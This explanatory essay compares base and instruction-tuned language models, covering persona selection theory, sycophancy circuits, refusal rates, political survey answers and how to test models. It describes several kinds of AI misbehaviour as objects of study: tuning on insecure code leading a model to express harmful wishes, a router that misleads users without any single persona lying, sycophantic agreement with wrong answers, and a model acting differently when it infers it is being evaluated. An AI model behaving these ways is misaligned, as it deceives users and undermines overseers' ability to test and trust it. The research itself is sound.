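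In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) gave the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B the same 84 unfinished sentences. After "The Heritage Foundation promotes...", the base model continued in the voice of that conservative think tank. After "The ACLU fights for...", it wrote as the civil liberties group, using "we". It called Medicare for All "a disaster for the American people" and abortion access "a right, not a privilege". A tester who used only one of these prompts might have concluded that the model was conservative or progressive, depending on the prompt.

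### The assistant as one character among many

One influential view is that a base model can produce many characters, and tuning makes one of them, the assistant, the default. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the fullest account of this view in *The Persona Selection Model*. They trace it to Andreas and the pseudonymous writer janus in 2022, and to Shanahan and colleagues in 2023.

The argument begins with what it takes to predict a story. Suppose Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job, without knowing that he has applied for it himself. To continue the story well, a model has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants. Pretraining therefore teaches it to predict many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. Later training refines one of these characters and makes it the usual speaker in the assistant's turn. Anthropic's *Persona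 Selection Model*, a shorter statement of the same view, describes the assistant before that later training as "pure roleplay".

The best evidence comes from training that has unexpectedly broad effects. Researchers have found that tuning a model to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests can make it express a wish to harm people. This makes more sense if training also changes which character the model predicts than if it teaches only a coding habit, because someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious. Training on the same code does not have this broad effect when the requests openly ask for insecure code.

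*Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a related effect from training only on third-person stories about people. The stories gave no direct evidence about the assistant, but it took on traits of the characters it resembled.

Evidence from inside the networks also links the assistant to characters from pretraining. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found directions for character traits in base checkpoints. Adding these directions to the finished model's internal states still changed the corresponding traits. Anthropic's *Assistant Axis* describes a direction that controls how closely a tuned model keeps to its assistant character. The base models had a very similar direction, associated with therapists, consultants and coaches. These findings show that tuning builds on existing representations, but not how much it adds.

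A simple version of the view failed a test in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026). The researchers tuned one model to prefer coastal sports teams and another to prefer southern ones. If the training made each model predict a typical fan from its region, their political answers should have moved apart. Both models' answers changed, but in similar ways and in no clear partisan direction. The tuned models also contradicted themselves more, so some of the change may have been noise.

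### Is the character the whole explanation?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior the character explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one extreme, the network has goals of its own and only plays the assistant, an idea often drawn as a monster called a shoggoth wearing a mask. At the other, the network is like an operating system that runs a simulation, and only the simulated characters have goals. In between, training may have added a simple router that chooses which character speaks.

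Their example of a router shows why the difference matters for testing. Suppose a model can produce Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. A developer trains the model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to produce a version of Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character lies, but the system still misleads the user. Testing Alice's honesty on other subjects would not reveal the switch.

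Tuned models give mixed evidence when prompted without the chat template. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 continued "Please write me a poem about cats" with the code of a notebook file, much as a base model might. This counts against the idea that the network always pursues goals of its own.

But Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message about a coin flip, where heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant a harmful task. The model continued the message with "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Over 50 variations, its base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. Tuning had therefore changed predictions outside the assistant's turn, as Nguyen also found. The assistant's preferences may have affected the model's predictions of other text, or the network may have acquired preferences that do not depend on the assistant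 character.

Critics also expect the view to become less accurate as developers use more reinforcement learning. One argument, from the discussion of *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, is that this training favors new circuits over the human-like ones from pretraining if the new ones do better on the task. A reply is that the network itself has no values, and that training can easily change the characters it produces. This mostly restates the view and doesn't show that the network would still have no goals of its own after heavy training. Marks and colleagues accept that it might have such goals, but they did not find the view less useful during 2025, when reinforcement learning grew substantially.

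The view is also hard to refute. Marks and colleagues count human-like behavior as evidence for it, such as when an assistant refers to "our ancestors" while explaining why humans crave sugar. They attribute many mistakes that no human would make to a network's failure to produce the character. Each explanation is plausible, but together they leave few observations that could count against the view. Its predictions about particular behaviors are easier to test.

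### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated opinion even when that opinion is wrong. *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied it in three instruction-tuned models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The study used factual MMLU questions that the model answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user added a line such as "I believe the answer is (B)".

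Each layer of these networks contains attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers ran the model with and without the opinion, then copied one head's output from the run without the opinion into the run with it. They measured how far this moved the model's preference back toward its original answer, on a scale where 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete return.

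Some heads in the first half of the network carried the user's opinion, while heads in later layers retrieved the answer. Replacing the outputs of only the four strongest early heads reduced sycophantic answers from 100 to 13.5 percent.

The researchers then repeated the experiment on the base model. Seven of its ten strongest early heads were also among the tuned model's top ten. The tuned model's top ten early heads had an average score of 0.116, while the same heads averaged 0.051 in the base model. The strongest late heads scored almost the same in both models (0.118 and 0.117). Tuning had strengthened an existing mechanism and left answer retrieval nearly unchanged.

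The doubling may overstate the change, because choosing the heads that were strongest in the tuned model favors that model. A line fitted to the scores of all the early heads has a slope of 1.33, which suggests an increase of about a third.

Chen and colleagues point out that tuning itself establishes that "I" is the user and "you" is the model, so for this comparison they gave both models the bare statement "The answer is (B)." A document that states an answer will often repeat it, so a base model that writes B may only be predicting a consistent text rather than showing a tendency to please people. Tuning may have turned this way of using earlier statements into a way of agreeing with users. The comparison covers only questions on which both models changed their answers, so it cannot show which model changes its answers more often.

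How often a tuned model gives in depends on what the user writes. When the user stated a wrong opinion, Llama changed its answer on 32.8 percent of the questions it clearly knew, counting a question if any of three such opinions changed the answer. When the user only asked whether the model was sure, without proposing an answer, the rates were 38.6 percent for Llama, 10.7 percent for Mistral and 0.8 percent for Gemma. This was the least effective kind of pressure tested on Mistral and Gemma, so a test that used it alone would have underestimated how often those two models give in.

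### Refusing a request

Base models refuse some harmful requests, so refusal doesn't come only from safety training. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to three base models and their chat versions. The base models refused 48 percent on average, and the chat versions refused 90 percent.

The pretraining data of two of the base models may have included text from ChatGPT. The third, LLaMA 1 7B, was trained on data collected before ChatGPT's release and still refused about half of the requests. Its refusals were shorter and blunter than its chat version's, and some were statements that it did not understand or was unable to help. The researchers counted refusals by looking for openings such as "I cannot", so the score does not distinguish objections from claims of inability. People on the internet often write that they can't help, and a model can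 learn to predict this without any safety training.

Later studies also found refusals, but at very different rates. *SafeEvo* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base versions of Llama-3-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B refused 48, 35 and 16 percent of harmful requests, respectively. Du and colleagues reported 21 percent for the base Llama-3.1-8B. The studies used different requests, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. The instruction-following confound also applies here, because a base model that doesn't refuse may wander off the subject instead of helping.

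A small change to the prompt can matter more than the choice of model. According to a comment on Kissane and colleagues' post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13 percent of harmful requests in a bare dialogue format. It refused all of them, though often by claiming incompetence, when the prompt began by describing an AI assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers" and did not mention refusing. The character view explains this well, because the description makes the speaker more likely to be someone who would decline.

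Wang and colleagues found that the first few tokens of a response also changed which requests the Olmo-3-7B base model refused. One opening led it to refuse many harmless requests along with the harmful ones, while another made it about as selective as Olmo's tuned versions. A base model therefore has no single refusal rate, and tuning makes one pattern of refusal much more dependable.

### Answering surveys

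Survey questions seem to measure a model's opinions directly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) built a test from 1,498 questions in Pew Research's surveys of Americans. They found that some models trained on human feedback tended to express only the dominant view of certain groups. For example, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 percent.

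Such a figure does not measure how strongly a model favors a politician. Tuned models often give their most probable answer nearly every time, which could turn a 60 to 40 lead into a nearly unanimous result. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) supports this reading with controlled experiments in which post-training amplified imbalances in opinion in the training text.

Newer comparisons of base and tuned models seem to conflict on which is more neutral. In an example from *Value Drifts* (2025), the base model's stance on immigration was neutral and the final model's was more supportive. Tam found nearly the reverse with Llama 3.1 8B, where the base model took sides and the tuned model wrote balanced summaries on every political prompt. "Neutral" can mean two things here. A base model's answers may be neutral on average because opposing views cancel out, whereas a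 tuned model may consistently avoid taking a side.

Tam also scored each prompt along a direction inside the network that separates Republican from Democratic tweets. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 1.75 in the base model and only 0.40 in the tuned model. Tam found this direction using the tuned model, so the base model's scores do not reliably show which party its internal states resemble.

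The form of the question also affects the result. Many studies that report a left-leaning bias make the model agree or disagree with a statement, so it cannot give a balanced answer. Tam suggests that the bias may come from this format. That may explain why the results differ, but the bias is still real. A model that leans left whenever it has to choose will do so for every user who demands a one-word answer, even if it writes balanced essays.

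Researchers also ask models to answer surveys as particular kinds of people, such as a retiree in India. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how much a single detail about the person changed the answers in seven pairs of base and trained models. Training multiplied the average effect by 0.76 to 4.96, depending on the model. Within OLMo 3, SFT strengthened the effect for 157 of 171 combinations of personal detail and task but weakened the effect of gender on all three tasks. Multiplying all of a base model's effects by a single number still predicted much of the trained model's effects, and using a separate number for each combination improved the predictions only modestly at best.

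The trained version reacted more strongly to these details in every survey comparison, but its answers sometimes matched real people's less well. Adjusting the temperature removed most of this disadvantage, so overconfidence probably caused much of it. The adjustment did not correct errors in how the model ranked groups, such as which of two groups was more likely to say yes.

### Choosing what to test

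A base model's answers do not reliably show how its tuned version will behave. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* compared a model pretrained on data meant to instill an assistant's values with one pretrained on ordinary data. At the end of pretraining, they scored 52.1 and 49.3 percent, respectively, on a test of those values, a difference that chance could easily explain. Most of the gap appeared only after both went through the same kind of post-training. A tester who examined only the base models would have concluded that the special data made little difference.

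A base model's behavior is also an unreliable guide to how its tuned version will behave. Claude Sonnet 4.5's strong preference for "heads" was absent from its base model, and the chat models in Kissane and colleagues' study refused almost twice as many harmful requests as their base models. If a developer releases both versions, each needs its own tests. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) raises the question of how much of a tuned model's behavior researchers can understand by questioning its base model. The shared directions for character traits suggest that researchers can learn something this way, such as which traits training could strengthen, but they still have to measure how strong those traits are in the tuned model.

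A result also depends on the template, prompt and sampling settings used with the model. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 writes poems about cats inside its chat template and may write notebook code outside it. Testers who report a refusal rate or a political leaning should therefore vary the wording of their prompts and include the exact prompts in the report. Zhou and colleagues found that after they reworded a prompt, new measurements predicted a model's answers better than adjusted old ones in all six models they tested.

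Testers should also try requests outside the task a model was tuned for, since the models that Hewitt and colleagues tuned on poems or recipes answered general requests too.

Detecting rare misbehavior takes many trials. If a model misbehaves with probability $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the chance of seeing no misbehavior is $(1-p)^n$. With 300 trials and a true rate of 1 percent, this is about 5 percent, so a clean result makes rates above 1 percent unlikely but is still compatible with 0.5 percent. If the true rate is 0.5 percent, a million similar conversations would include about 5,000 failures. The calculation also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use and that the model treats them the same way. A model that recognizes a test can behave differently. Marks and colleagues describe a model that learned from documents about itself to add type hints to its Python code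 during evaluations, and it did so when it could infer that it was being evaluated.
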